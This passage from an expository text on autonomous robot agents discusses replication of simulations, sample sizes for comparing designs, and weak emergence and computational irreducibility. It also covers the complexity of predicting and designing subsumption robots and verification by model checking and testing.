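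Two differences in order affected the results. In the original, agents interacted before they reproduced, but in the replication births and deaths came first, so new arrivals could not receive help before their first chance to reproduce. The population was therefore smaller, and the results varied more from run to run. The original also shuffled the list of agents before each round of reproduction, while the replication kept one arbitrary order throughout a run, so the same agents always got the first chance at the free sites.

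With both differences removed, two of the three measures agreed statistically, but cooperation was still about 2.6 points too high. Wilensky and Rand set this aside because the original paper's main claim concerned ethnocentrism, which had appeared in every version. That is reasonable, but nobody had fully explained why two programs that follow the same four steps still differed.

How closely a replication has to match the original depends on what one wants to conclude. Wilensky and Rand distinguish identical numbers, statistically similar distributions, and the same direction of effect when an input changes, and they chose the second. Identical numbers are a very strict standard, since even the same program on the same machine with the same parameters does not always produce them.

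Other replications have overturned the original conclusion. *Appearances can be deceiving* describes an attempt to reproduce Axelrod's influential 1986 simulation of how social norms evolve. Running the model for longer produced the opposite result, as did slightly changing some of its parameters or arbitrary assumptions.

### Comparing two designs

An engineer who has added a subsystem wants to know whether the agent has improved. Suppose the old design really succeeds in 70 per cent of runs and the new one in 85 per cent. The number of runs needed for each design is approximately

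n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference between equally good designs to 5 per cent. The value 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance, called the power of the test, of detecting the real difference. With 0.70 and 0.85, n comes to about 120.

Twenty runs of each design are too few to show reliably which is better. On average, the worse design succeeds 14 times and the better one 17, and the chance of a statistically significant result is only about 20 per cent. In about one comparison out of six, the worse design does at least as well as the better one. An engineer who tests several small changes with 20 runs each will probably discard some good ones and keep some that do nothing.

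Having only ten runs was less of a problem for Wilensky and Rand because each of their figures was an average over many agents or actions and varied by only a few percentage points between runs. A run gives much less information when its only result is whether a robot finished its job.

Using the same seeds for both designs can reduce the number of runs needed. If the seed determines where the rocks and hills are, both designs face the same terrains, and differences in terrain difficulty largely cancel out. In the best case, the new design succeeds on every seed where the old one does, and on another 15 in every 100. A test that uses only the seeds where just one design succeeds then reaches the same power with about 50 runs of each design instead of 120. If one design's success on a seed is unrelated to the other's, sharing seeds does not reduce the number of runs.

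Sharing seeds also takes some care, because a program usually draws all its random numbers from one sequence. If the new subsystem uses one extra number, every later draw shifts by one place and the two robots no longer face the same events. The usual remedy is to give the terrain, the sensor errors and each subsystem a separate sequence. Even then, the runs of a chaotic agent soon diverge and share fewer and fewer chance events.

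Runs that start differently can also become identical. Fatès describes pairs of grid simulations that start from different states but use the same rule and the same random sequence of updates. Some of these pairs quickly become identical and stay so. The random numbers then determine the course of the run, and the starting state hardly matters. A tester who tried such a system from 100 starting states with a single seed would learn little more than from one run.

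An average can also hide differences between runs. Suppose one design brings home 50 of 100 rocks in every run, while another brings home all 100 in half its runs and gets stuck and brings home none in the other half. Both average 50. The second has a fault that someone may be able to find and repair, but only the full list of results reveals it. Saif and Gade's game behaves similarly near its critical point, where the grid can be either all defectors or a lasting mixture, and the average describes neither.

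Lerman and colleagues favour equations for average behaviour, but they likewise warn that such equations do not reproduce any single experiment. This hardly matters in large groups of fairly independent agents, because the fluctuations are relatively small. Lerman and colleagues cite a model of ants in which the average and the exact calculation agreed even for groups as small as ten. Averages become misleading near critical points, or when the agents' actions are strongly correlated, as they would be if all the rock collectors followed one misleading trail.

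Stopping a run too early can also hide a failure. Saif and Gade saw cooperation last an extremely long time before it collapsed when they ran simulations just below their critical probability. To locate the transition, they discarded the first million steps of each run. Roca and colleagues criticize an earlier survey of such games because some of its simulations ran for less than a tenth of the time they needed to settle.

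### The gap between simulation and reality

A thousand simulation runs show precisely how the simulator behaves, but they do not correct an error present in every run.

Brooks warned in *Intelligence without representation* that someone who tests a robot in a simplified world can easily build a part that relies on one of the simplifications without noticing. Other parts then come to rely on that part, and when the robot moves to the real world, the builder may have to redo all of them. Brooks accepted starting with a simple robot, as long as it worked in the real world from the beginning.

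One researcher's simulator shows how hard it is to avoid simplifications. It added random errors to each movement, which partly cancel over a long run, but his real robot's compass made the same errors every time the robot returned to a place. A robot that copes with random errors may fail with repeated ones, and more simulation runs with new seeds would not reveal this.

Roboticists have tried to narrow the gap between simulation and reality with more detailed simulators. In *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors*, Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead accept that a swarm simulator will often be wrong and use a simple one to decide which physical experiments to run. They built it from measurements of how their individual robots moved and sensed, including small differences between them. They then varied the robots' speed and turning rate in 56 simulations and mapped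 which combinations produced a rotating circle.

Using the map, the researchers got six real robots to form a circle and eight to spread out evenly within the first few attempts, and they found a group behaviour they had not been looking for. But when they tried nine of the mapped combinations on real robots, only five gave the predicted outcome. Nine trials are too few to measure the simulator's accuracy precisely, since the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 21 and 86 per cent. They do show that a single success in simulation is a poor reason to expect the same outcome on real robots.

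Vega, Zhu and their colleagues argue that the map is still useful after a failure. If robots fail to form a circle, for example, the cause may be their speed or turning rate rather than too few robots. An experimenter can use the map to decide which of these to change first, then test that choice in the next physical trial.

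## Is the behaviour unpredictable in principle, or only in practice?

The map helped Vega, Zhu and their colleagues, but someone first had to run 56 simulations to draw it. Some philosophers and scientists argue that there can be no better way to predict certain systems than to run them. They say that even a person who knew every part of such a system, its whole environment and its exact starting state would have to work out its behaviour step by step. If this were true of robots, better tools could never remove the difficulty of predicting them.

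The strict form of the argument does not apply to real robots. A robot's memory and any computer model of its world are finite, so a program could in principle examine every state the modelled robot can reach. In practice, there may be too many states for the search ever to finish.

### Weak emergence

Bedau (1997) made the idea precise in *Weak Emergence*. He considers a system of small parts and a rule, the microdynamic, that determines how the parts change from one moment to the next. The system's external conditions are its starting state and anything that later enters from outside, including every chance event. A macrostate is a property of the whole, such as steady growth, that consists entirely of the states of the parts. It is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, but only by simulating the system, which means applying the microdynamic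 repeatedly.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life. Each cell on a grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies unless two or three are. Some patterns can be predicted without simulation. A glider, for example, is a group of five living cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it will move 1,000 cells in 4,000 steps if it hits nothing.

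The R pentomino also starts with five living cells, but it spreads irregularly and throws off gliders. Bedau writes that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. Running it shows that it settles after 1,103 steps into still and blinking patterns, with a few gliders moving away.

The definition of weak emergence does not depend on human limitations, because even a being with unlimited computing speed would have to simulate the system, though it would get the answer sooner than we would. The definition does not depend on chaos either. Bedau accepts that sensitivity to the starting state is one source of weak emergence, but he finds weak emergence in complex systems generally, chaotic or not.

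A weakly emergent behaviour can still be predictable in the everyday sense. A computer can often simulate a robot faster than the robot moves, so an engineer with a perfect simulator could know today what the robot will do tomorrow. Simulation is less useful for questions about all starting states or all future times. One run can show that the robot can get stuck, but a million steps without trouble do not show that it never will.

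### The argument that there is no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less computation than the process itself performs. To know the state after a million steps, one has to compute a million steps or do an equivalent amount of work. The strongest argument that agents can be unpredictable in principle combines this idea with a fact about computation:

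1. Some systems of simple interacting parts can carry out any computation that a computer can.
2. No general shortcut gives the outcome of such a system.
3. An agent built from many interacting subsystems can be such a system.
4. Therefore, the only general way to find out what such an agent will do is to run it.

Mathematicians have proved that some simple systems can carry out any computation. In the Game of Life, streams of gliders can serve as signals, and John Conway, the game's inventor, proved that they can form the logic circuits of a computer. An even simpler example is a single row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules for such a row, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Under rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns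 white if both neighbours are black. All other cells stay as they are. Matthew Cook proved that this rule can carry out any computation, given the right starting row.

Whether a shortcut exists depends on the question. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a computation ever ends. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program ends on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that reads any program p and uses H to check whether p ends when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H cannot exist.

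Wolfram's claim is broader because it also covers the state after a fixed number of steps. It is a hypothesis based on numerical experiments. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, points out that Wolfram neither proves the hypothesis nor says exactly what counts as a step of computation.

A process can also look irreducible when it isn't. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. The results look random, and Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the rule as an example of a class for which Wolfram says there is no shortcut. But a cell's colour after 1,024 steps depends on only two cells in the starting row, those 1,024 places to its left and right. The cell is black if exactly one of those two was black. Working through every step would take about a million updates.

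Rule 90 also shows that a lack of information and a lack of computing power are different obstacles. Someone who knew the 2,047 starting cells between the two that determine the colour, but not those two, could only guess the colour, however fast their computer. *Predicting Cellular Automata* (Toole and Page, 2018) tested a predictor with only local information on the 256 rules. It did well on rules that settle into a fixed state and badly on most rules with random-looking or complex patterns. Its accuracy varied widely on rules with regular patterns.

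Chaos makes a system hard to predict mainly because the starting state would have to be known extremely precisely. The computation itself may not be hard. A 2011 blog post, *butterflies and complexity theories*, asks how much computation it takes to locate a point approximately after applying a simple chaotic formula to it many times. The post reports finding a widespread belief that the amount must be large, but no proof.

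The premise about agents is the weakest, because the proofs require unlimited memory, and each module in Brooks's robot has only a few states and stores a few values. But a robot can also use its surroundings as memory. The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a device with a few internal states that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols. A robot with a few internal states could do the same by walking along an endless line, laying and removing crumbs. The argument would apply to such a robot, but no real robot has unlimited space or crumbs.

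### What irreducibility does not rule out

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility rules out only prediction that meets the very highest standards, even for a system that can carry out any computation. He considers several ways to define irreducibility precisely and finds that none supports a stronger conclusion.

If irreducibility means that Turing's result applies, no single method can predict the behaviour in every case, but there may still be many methods that each work for a broad range of cases.

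If "unpredictable in principle" means that no faster algorithm exists, then unpredictability depends on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example is a population that starts with one bacterium and doubles for n generations. Adding the new bacteria one at a time takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions. Doubling the total each generation takes n steps, and calculating 2ⁿ directly takes a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of n. But two algorithms whose steps grow at the same rate can still differ in speed, so the faster one can predict the slower one's result. Comparing growth rates therefore guarantees unpredictability only as n goes to infinity.

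If "unpredictable in principle" means that prediction is NP-hard, only exact prediction is infeasible. Fast approximate methods exist for many NP-hard problems, such as seating wedding guests so that friends share a table and enemies don't.

Tabatabaei Ghomi then argues that prediction is a matter of degree. Weather forecasters grade predictions with the Brier score, which for two possible outcomes runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst. If two forecasters are both right on 60 per cent of days, the one who always claims 60 per cent confidence scores 0.48, and the one who always claims 90 per cent scores 0.66.

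If prediction comes in degrees, Bedau faces a dilemma. Calling a system "unpredictable" whenever it can't be predicted perfectly would make every physical system unpredictable, so the term wouldn't distinguish between them. But under a weaker standard of prediction, an irreducible system may still be predictable.

The objection refutes the claim that these agents are guaranteed to be unpredictable, but it does not show that any particular agent is predictable enough to be useful. It also helps more with some questions than others. An approximate answer is enough if the question is how long 256 robots need to collect 100 rocks. But whether a robot gets stuck after its first delivery is a yes-or-no question, and the answer may depend on a few centimetres of sensor range.

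Bedau later suggested that emergence comes in degrees. One proposed measure is the amount of simulation needed to derive a behaviour. Tabatabaei Ghomi notes that this amount depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as the formal language and what counts as a step, which makes it hard to compare different systems. This matters less to an engineer than to a philosopher, because an engineer can ask how much computing time a prediction takes on the available machine.

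In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain objects that Bedau's definition also covers patternless noise, if simulation is the only way to derive it. She would also require the macrostate to be compressible, meaning that its description can be shorter than a list of every cell's state. Under her definition, an emergent behaviour has a pattern that someone can describe after the fact, even though nobody could have derived the behaviour without simulation.

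### Predicting at a coarser scale

Giving up detail can sometimes make an irreducible system predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on Wolfram's 256 rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour, and looked for a new rule that the blocks followed. Running the original rule and then grouping the cells had to give exactly the same result as grouping the cells first and then running the new rule.

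Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and coloured a block black only if all three of its cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block will be black in the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. A row of 100 black blocks therefore loses one block at each end in every step of rule 128 and disappears after 50 steps, or 150 steps of rule 146. We can predict this without a simulation, but not the colours of the cells around the row.

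They found such descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether the other 16 resisted for a deep reason or because the computers were too slow. A longer paper by the same researchers, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, includes these examples:

| Original system | Coarser description | What it can be used to predict |
|---|---|---|
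| Rule 146, looks random | Rule 128 | How long large black areas last |
| Rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic | Three colours for empty, half-full and full stretches of road | Where the traffic jams are |
| Rule 105, regular | Rule 150, about equally complex | The larger shapes, but only by running rule 150 |
| Rule 110, can carry out any computation | Rule 0, everything turns white | That one five-cell pattern never appears after the start |
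| Albert and Culik's automaton, can carry out any computation | Four colours that never change | Where three kinds of lasting structure are |

Prediction is harder than the figure of 240 suggests. Some of the coarser rules are as complex as the originals, and others leave out almost nothing. One description of rule 110, for example, merges only two of the 64 possible blocks of six cells. The prediction that follows from rule 0 is correct but nearly useless, as Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge. Albert and Culik's automaton is a better example, but Albert and Culik had left part of its rule table blank. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks by having cells keep their current colour, which probably helped to produce structures that never change.

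Still, these examples show that an irreducible system can be predictable in some respects. Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe a simple way to build such a system. If every cell carries a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, the whole system is irreducible, but the digits are easy to predict. Similarly, an agent could contain a very complicated subsystem that never affects its wheels.

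A coarser description of a robot's behaviour is useful if it includes what the user needs to know. For example, Bullen and Ranjan's chaotic wall follower keeps to a narrow channel, but a user can't predict from this alone whether the robot will hit a vase left in that channel.

### Finite agents

If a system has finitely many joint states, a program can list them all, draw an arrow from each state to every state that can follow it, and search the resulting map. *Reachability problems for communicating finite state machines* calls this exhaustive reachability analysis, and notes that it settles, at least in principle, every question about which states the system can reach. The method also handles chance events, because a state can have several arrows. Therefore, no question about a finite agent in a finite modelled world is undecidable.

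The computation required can be enormous, however. A rock-collecting robot on a grid of 100 by 100 squares has 10,000 possible positions. A single rock has 10,001, because it may lie on any square or be in the robot's grip. Together they make about 100 million states, which a computer can search easily. With 100 identical rocks, at most one to a square, there are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to arrange the rocks alone. The robot's rules are the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from its environment.

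If subsystems send each other messages that wait in queues of unlimited length, the number of states can be infinite, and a search through them may never finish. Brooks's robot avoids this because its input lines hold only the newest message.

### How hard is it to predict what a network of subsystems can do?

Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size n, such as n² or n³, and computer scientists usually call such a method efficient. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. No efficient method can solve all cases of an NP-hard problem unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently (P = NP), which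 most researchers doubt. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem that belongs to NP. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Its hardest problems are called PSPACE-complete, and researchers believe they are harder than NP-complete problems.

Reachability is the problem closest to predicting an agent's behaviour. It involves deciding whether a particular joint state can ever occur, given the subsystems, their connections and their starting states. This is PSPACE-complete for general networks of finite-state subsystems. *Reachability in Cooperating Systems with Architectural Constraints is PSPACE-Complete* (Majster-Cederbaum and Semmelrock, 2013) proves that the problem is just as hard when the subsystems form a line, in which each interacts only with its neighbours, or a star, in which the others interact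 only with a central subsystem.

The proof for the line uses a Turing machine with a limited tape. Each subsystem represents one cell of the tape. Its state records the symbol in the cell, whether the machine's head is there and, if so, the machine's internal state. When the head moves, two neighbouring subsystems change state together. The line can reach a certain kind of joint state exactly when the machine accepts its input. A general shortcut for predicting lines of simple subsystems would therefore be a shortcut for every computation that needs only limited memory. This is the finite counterpart of the argument from rule 110.

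Brooks's modules exchange messages without a common clock, so they are more like the machines in *An automata-based approach for synchronizable mailbox communication* (2024), each of which receives its messages in a mailbox. Reachability is PSPACE-complete for a class of these networks whose exchanges follow a certain orderly pattern.

Some networks are easy to predict, but it may be hard to tell which ones. In *On the predictability of coupled automata*, Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1991) studied identical automata under a shared control rule that treats them all alike. Such a system is easy to predict if swapping the names of the automaton's states leaves the rule unchanged, and hard to predict otherwise. They proved that no general method can determine whether a given control rule has this property.

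### Designing an agent for a task

Designing an agent is a different problem from predicting one. The engineer wants to know whether any agent can do a given task in a given world. Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003), in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, determined how hard this is when the agent must succeed within a limited number of actions and is reactive, which they define as choosing an action from the current state of the world alone.

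If the world is deterministic but its response can depend on everything that has happened before, designing a successful agent is NP-complete. Suppose a corridor has n switches, and the agent sets each one up or down as it passes. A door at the end opens only if the settings satisfy a given logical formula. Designing an agent that gets through the door means finding settings that satisfy the formula, which is a standard NP-complete problem. Checking a finished design is easy because a single run shows whether the door opens.

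Now suppose chance sets other switches in the corridor, and the agent has to get through whatever the outcome. The design problem then belongs to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is harder than NP. Checking a design becomes harder too, because one run is no longer enough and the number of possible runs can double with every extra switch. For agents that remember everything, the design problem is PSPACE-complete, which is harder still. Restricting the design to reactive agents therefore makes it somewhat easier in an uncertain world, though there are some tasks that no reactive agent can do.

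The difficulty of design also depends on assumptions about how the world responds and how long the agent may take. Design takes only polynomial time if the world's response depends just on its current state and the agent's action, according to earlier work that Laurence and colleagues cite. Wooldridge and Dunne proved in 2005 that the general problem is undecidable if the agent may take unlimited time.

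### Adapting a subsumption architecture

An engineer whose robot can already do part of a task would rather modify it than start again. In *Ignorance is Bliss*, Wareham, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) proved that modifying a robot with a simplified subsumption architecture can also be very hard, even in a deliberately simple world.

The world is a map of squares. Each square is free or an obstacle and has a type, such as a colour. Only the robot moves, and it can go north, south, east or west. It must be able to start on any free square and reach any other, which is specially marked, by a route of any length. Its sensors detect only whether a given type of square is present within a certain distance. Each layer has a condition, such as "red is present and blue is not", and a direction to move in when the condition holds. The layers have a fixed order, and links let a higher layer inhibit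 or override a lower layer's output.

Wareham and colleagues considered two ways to repair a robot that can't reach every square. In reconfiguration, the engineer may add a limited number of layers from a library and change a limited number of links. In design, the engineer may invent the new layers. Both problems are NP-hard, even if the engineer can only change links between existing layers.

Trying every possible wiring soon becomes impractical as layers are added. Each pair of layers can have no link, an inhibiting link or an overriding link. Five layers form 10 pairs, which allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 wirings, and a computer can try them all. Ten layers form 45 pairs, which allow about 3 × 10²¹ wirings, too many to try. However, a large number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem NP-hard.

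Wareham and colleagues then asked which restrictions make the problem tractable. They call a problem tractable for certain quantities if the time needed to solve it grows only polynomially with everything else, however fast it grows with those quantities. If those quantities are small, one can then solve even large cases.

| What is small | Reconfiguration | Design of new layers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes and length of conditions | Intractable | Intractable |
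| The above and the number of layers in the finished robot | Intractable | Intractable |
| Number of layers in the finished robot and in the library | Tractable | Does not apply |
| Number of types of square the robot can distinguish | Tractable | Not settled |
| Number of types and length of conditions | Tractable | Tractable |

The proofs show that having few layers and making few changes isn't enough to guarantee an efficient general method, although the success of small robots that engineers built one layer at a time had suggested otherwise. An engineer who may invent new layers has no such method even when the robot has few layers, so these results don't explain the rule of thumb about ten layers.

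It helps more if the robot can distinguish only a few features of the world. With three types of square, there are at most eight combinations of sensor readings. For each combination, the robot can move in four directions or do nothing, so there are at most 5⁸ = 390,625 ways for it to respond, however many layers it has. But a robot with such poor senses may be unable to do the task, in which case the search ends quickly without a solution.

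### Checking a finished design

In this grid world, checking a design is much easier than finding one. The robot has no memory and the world doesn't change, so a robot that returns to a square while heading for the same goal will loop forever. On a map with m free squares, each trip therefore needs at most m steps before the robot arrives or repeats itself. Checking all of the roughly m² combinations of start and goal takes at most about m³ steps. For 400 squares, that is 64 million steps, which a computer can run quickly.

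Checking is easy here because the input is a map that lists every place the robot can be. A network of subsystems may have a one-page description but billions of joint states. Rocks, crumbs and internal timers also multiply the number of states while adding little to the description. If each of the 400 squares may or may not hold a crumb, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements, and the limit of m³ steps no longer applies. Efficient checking therefore depends on how much information the robot and its world can store, and the grid world does not show that engineers can always check a design quickly.

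### What worst-case results say about a typical robot

All these hardness results are about the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no method solves every case efficiently unless P equals NP. Most cases may still be easy, including all the ones that engineers care about. *A Heuristic for Reachability Problem in Asynchronous Binary Automata Networks* (2018) describes a technique for a kind of network that biologists use to model genes. By analysing the network's structure without listing its states, the technique can often determine in polynomial time whether a state is reachable, though it doesn't work for every network.

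Wareham and colleagues argue that their hardness results also hold for more realistic robots and worlds, because the simple ones are special cases of them. This is correct for any method that has to work for all such robots and worlds, but a particular vacuum cleaner may still be easy to adapt. Engineers tend to choose designs they can understand and abandon the ones they can't get to work, so the robots they build are not a random sample of all possible designs. Nobody seems to have measured how often real subsumption robots resemble the hard cases in the proofs.

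The results also describe how the required computation grows with problem size, which says little about how hard the problem is at any one size. A robot with five layers may be easy to rewire by brute force even though the general problem is NP-hard, and a polynomial method can be too slow on a large enough map.

Finally, all these problems start from a complete description of the agent and its world. Robot builders seldom have one, and explaining why a robot fails on ground that nobody has measured doesn't require chaos or complexity theory.

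## What can be proved or tested before such an agent is used?

The hardness proofs rule out an efficient method that works for every agent. An engineer about to put a particular robot among people has the narrower question of whether that robot meets a few stated requirements. Verification means showing that it does, by proof or by testing.

Checking every subsystem does not show whether the agent will meet its requirements, because most requirements concern the agent's behavior in its world. For example, no single rule can meet or violate the requirement that a delivered rock stays at the base. The endless lifting and dropping of a rock required two correct rules and a rock that stayed visible, so it could only occur in the running robot.

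Swarms have the same problem on a larger scale. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) mentions a robot whose only fault was that its wheels did not turn. It kept its whole swarm from moving, including robots whose wheels worked. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) points out that engineers may verify one robot in a team from a mathematical specification and another from its source code, and that the team may still behave differently from either robot. Nobody has settled how best to link such results to a proof about the team.

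### The "surprise me" objection

*Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2012) quotes Lou Mazzucchelli's complaint that systems with emergent behaviour are equivalent to a specification that says "surprise me". Verifying a system requires a statement of what it should do. If its own designers can't say what it will do, there seems to be nothing to check it against.

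A requirement only has to limit an agent's behaviour, and we can often verify that the agent will stay within the limit without predicting exactly what it will do. In the rock-collecting robots, the drop rule is the only one that puts a rock down, and it acts only at the base. So as long as the grippers don't slip, each rock is always where it started, in a robot's grip, or at the base. We know this without predicting any robot's path.

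The objection still partly holds, because somebody has to think of each limit. A robot that never moves also satisfies the limit about the rocks, so the engineer needs a second requirement that rocks do arrive, which is harder to state. Winikoff notes that "eventually" can be too weak, since a delivery after a hundred years would count. It can also be too strong, since a closed bridge may make delivery impossible. The checks will also miss any surprising behavior that violates none of the listed requirements.

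### Searching every state of a small model

Model checking automatically examines all reachable states of a mathematical model to see whether a requirement holds. If the requirement fails, the program returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, calls model checking essentially a brute-force search. Gordon mentions a model checker that found an error in a system meant to protect buildings from earthquakes. The error would have made the vibrations worse.

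A small model of a rock collector shows how the search works. The robot moves along a corridor of three squares, numbered 0 to 2. It starts at the base on square 0, and one rock lies on square 2. The robot has the drop, return and pick-up rules, and below them the random rule, which moves it to a neighbouring square. The pick-up rule includes the repair that stops it from acting at the base. The robot can be on any of the three squares, and the rock can be on any of them or in the robot's grip, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 joint states. The requirement is that a rock lying at the base never leaves it.

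The program begins with the starting state, lists every state that can follow it, then every state that can follow those, and stops when it finds no new ones. In the first case, the robot can detect and grasp a rock only on its own square. The search finds nine states, and the robot does not take the rock from the base in any of them. The other three states, in which the rock lies on square 1, never occur because no rule puts it there. The requirement therefore holds in every run of this model, regardless of the run's length or random choices.

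Now suppose the robot can also detect and reach a rock on a neighbouring square. The search returns this counterexample:

| Step | Robot's square | Rock | Rule in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (base) | Square 2 | Random |
| 1 | 1 | Square 2 | Pick-up |
| 2 | 1 | In the grip | Return |
| 3 | 0 (base) | In the grip | Drop |
| 4 | 0 (base) | Square 0 (base) | Random |
| 5 | 1 | Square 0 (base) | Pick-up, which takes the rock out of the base |

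An engineer could find this loop by thinking hard about the length of the arm. The program finds it without that insight, but only if the arm's length is correct in the model. If the engineer models a reach of one square and the real arm is longer, the program will report that the requirement holds.

### State explosion

Each additional robot or rock multiplies the number of joint states, a problem known as state explosion. Gordon notes that the time needed to check a requirement on a whole group grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the three-square corridor, if each robot can carry one rock, the numbers are:

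| Robots and rocks | States if the model tracks each one | States if the model only counts them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 12 | 12 |
| 2 of each | 207 | 69 |
| 5 of each | 3,642,084 | 2,232 |
| 10 of each | about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ | 71,643 |

A computer that checks a million states per second would need about 15 years to check a system of ten robots and ten rocks in a world of only three squares.

The last column treats the robots as interchangeable because they are identical, and does the same for the rocks. If the requirement doesn't mention a particular robot, the model only has to record how many robots stand on each square, not which ones. Computer scientists call this symmetry reduction, and *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) applies it to swarm navigation. The smaller model gives the same answer as the full one, but it may still be too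 large to check. Ten robots can swap places in 10! ways, and so can ten rocks, so symmetry reduction cuts the number of states by at most a factor of 10! × 10!, or about 10¹³. A large hall has far too many states for that to be enough.

Other techniques handle large sets of similar states together. Gordon cites a check of a system with 10¹²⁰ states, but adds that many such techniques work only for certain kinds of system and few are fully automatic. Robots have been harder to check. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes experiments by Clare Dixon and colleagues in which checking was feasible only for fewer than four robots when the model of each robot was very close to its actual program.

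An engineer can always shrink a model by leaving things out, but with emergent behaviour the engineer doesn't know in advance which details matter. For example, someone who thought the length of the arm was a detail would have left it out, and so removed the loop from the model too.

### Proving each part under assumptions about the others

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the joint model. Engineers write a contract for each subsystem, listing its guarantees and its assumptions about the other subsystems and the world. They prove each contract separately, then check that every assumption follows from another subsystem's guarantee or from a known fact about the world. With ten subsystems of four states each, this can mean ten small searches instead of one through up to 1,048,576 joint states.

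The method would have exposed the fault in the steering subsystems A and B, each of which shrinks a robot's errors when it acts alone, while the two amplify them when they take turns. Let P be the largest position error that the engineer will accept and H the largest heading error. Subsystem A halves the position error and adds twice the heading error, so it can keep the position error within P only if

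P/2 + 2H ≤ P, which means H ≤ P/4

By the same calculation, subsystem B can keep the heading error within H only if P ≤ H/4. Together, the two conditions require P ≤ P/16, which is impossible for any P above zero. The engineer therefore finds out on paper that no pair of limits lets both contracts hold. The fault here is real, but in other cases a failure to fit two contracts together may only mean that the engineer needs better limits or a cleverer argument.

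Contracts that depend on each other need care. If two robots meet at a doorway and each guarantees to go through once the other has gone, both can meet their contracts by waiting forever. Mutual assumptions are safe if both guarantees hold at the start and each guarantee for the next step relies only on what the other robot has done so far, because the proof can then proceed one step at a time. Such a proof can show that something never happens, but showing that something eventually happens also requires at least one robot to go without waiting for the other.

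Writing the assumptions down is useful even without a proof. Brooks suggested describing a robot's approach to a power outlet as a series of camera images in which the outlet is always visible and never looks smaller than in the image before. This description can be true only if no other behaviour turns the robot or backs it away, and obstacle avoidance does both. An engineer who writes it down will notice that it fails whenever a chair is in the way, and will have to accept a weaker guarantee.

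The assumptions about the world remain the weak point. Engineers can prove that another subsystem meets its guarantee, but they have to measure whether the floor is level or the sensor detects glass, and those conditions must still hold when the agent is used.

### Swarms of any size

Model checking a swarm of three robots proves nothing about a swarm of four, but some requirements can be proved for every swarm size at once. For example, the argument that rocks only ever come to rest at the base applies to each robot separately, so it holds for 8 robots and for 256.

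That approach fails when the requirement concerns several robots together, such as "there is never more than one robot in the doorway". For such requirements, a model can record whether each situation contains no robots, one robot, or more than one. In the three-square corridor, a robot can be in six situations: on any of the three squares, with or without a rock. The robots' part of the model then has at most 3⁶ = 729 states, whether the swarm has 5 members or 5,000.

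The model is less precise than the swarm it represents. When a robot leaves a square marked "more than one", the model doesn't record whether one robot or several are left, so it has to allow both. It therefore includes every run of the real swarm, plus some that can't happen. If the requirement holds in the model, it holds for swarms of every size. If it fails, the counterexample may be one of the impossible runs, so the engineer has to check it by hand. Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio have published a technique for robot swarms based on this idea, called counter abstraction.

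Models that count robots also tend to leave out where the robots are. The 2018 survey describes a model that researchers used to predict how likely a swarm was to gather. It included the probabilities that a robot joins or leaves a cluster, but not the robots' positions. Such a model may be good enough for deciding how many robots to buy, but researchers can't use it to show that the robots will keep clear of a doorway.

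### What a clean test record is worth

Testing needs no model of the world if it takes place in the world, but each run covers only one case. Suppose an agent fails in a share p of its runs. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance has dropped to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

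Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n test runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim.

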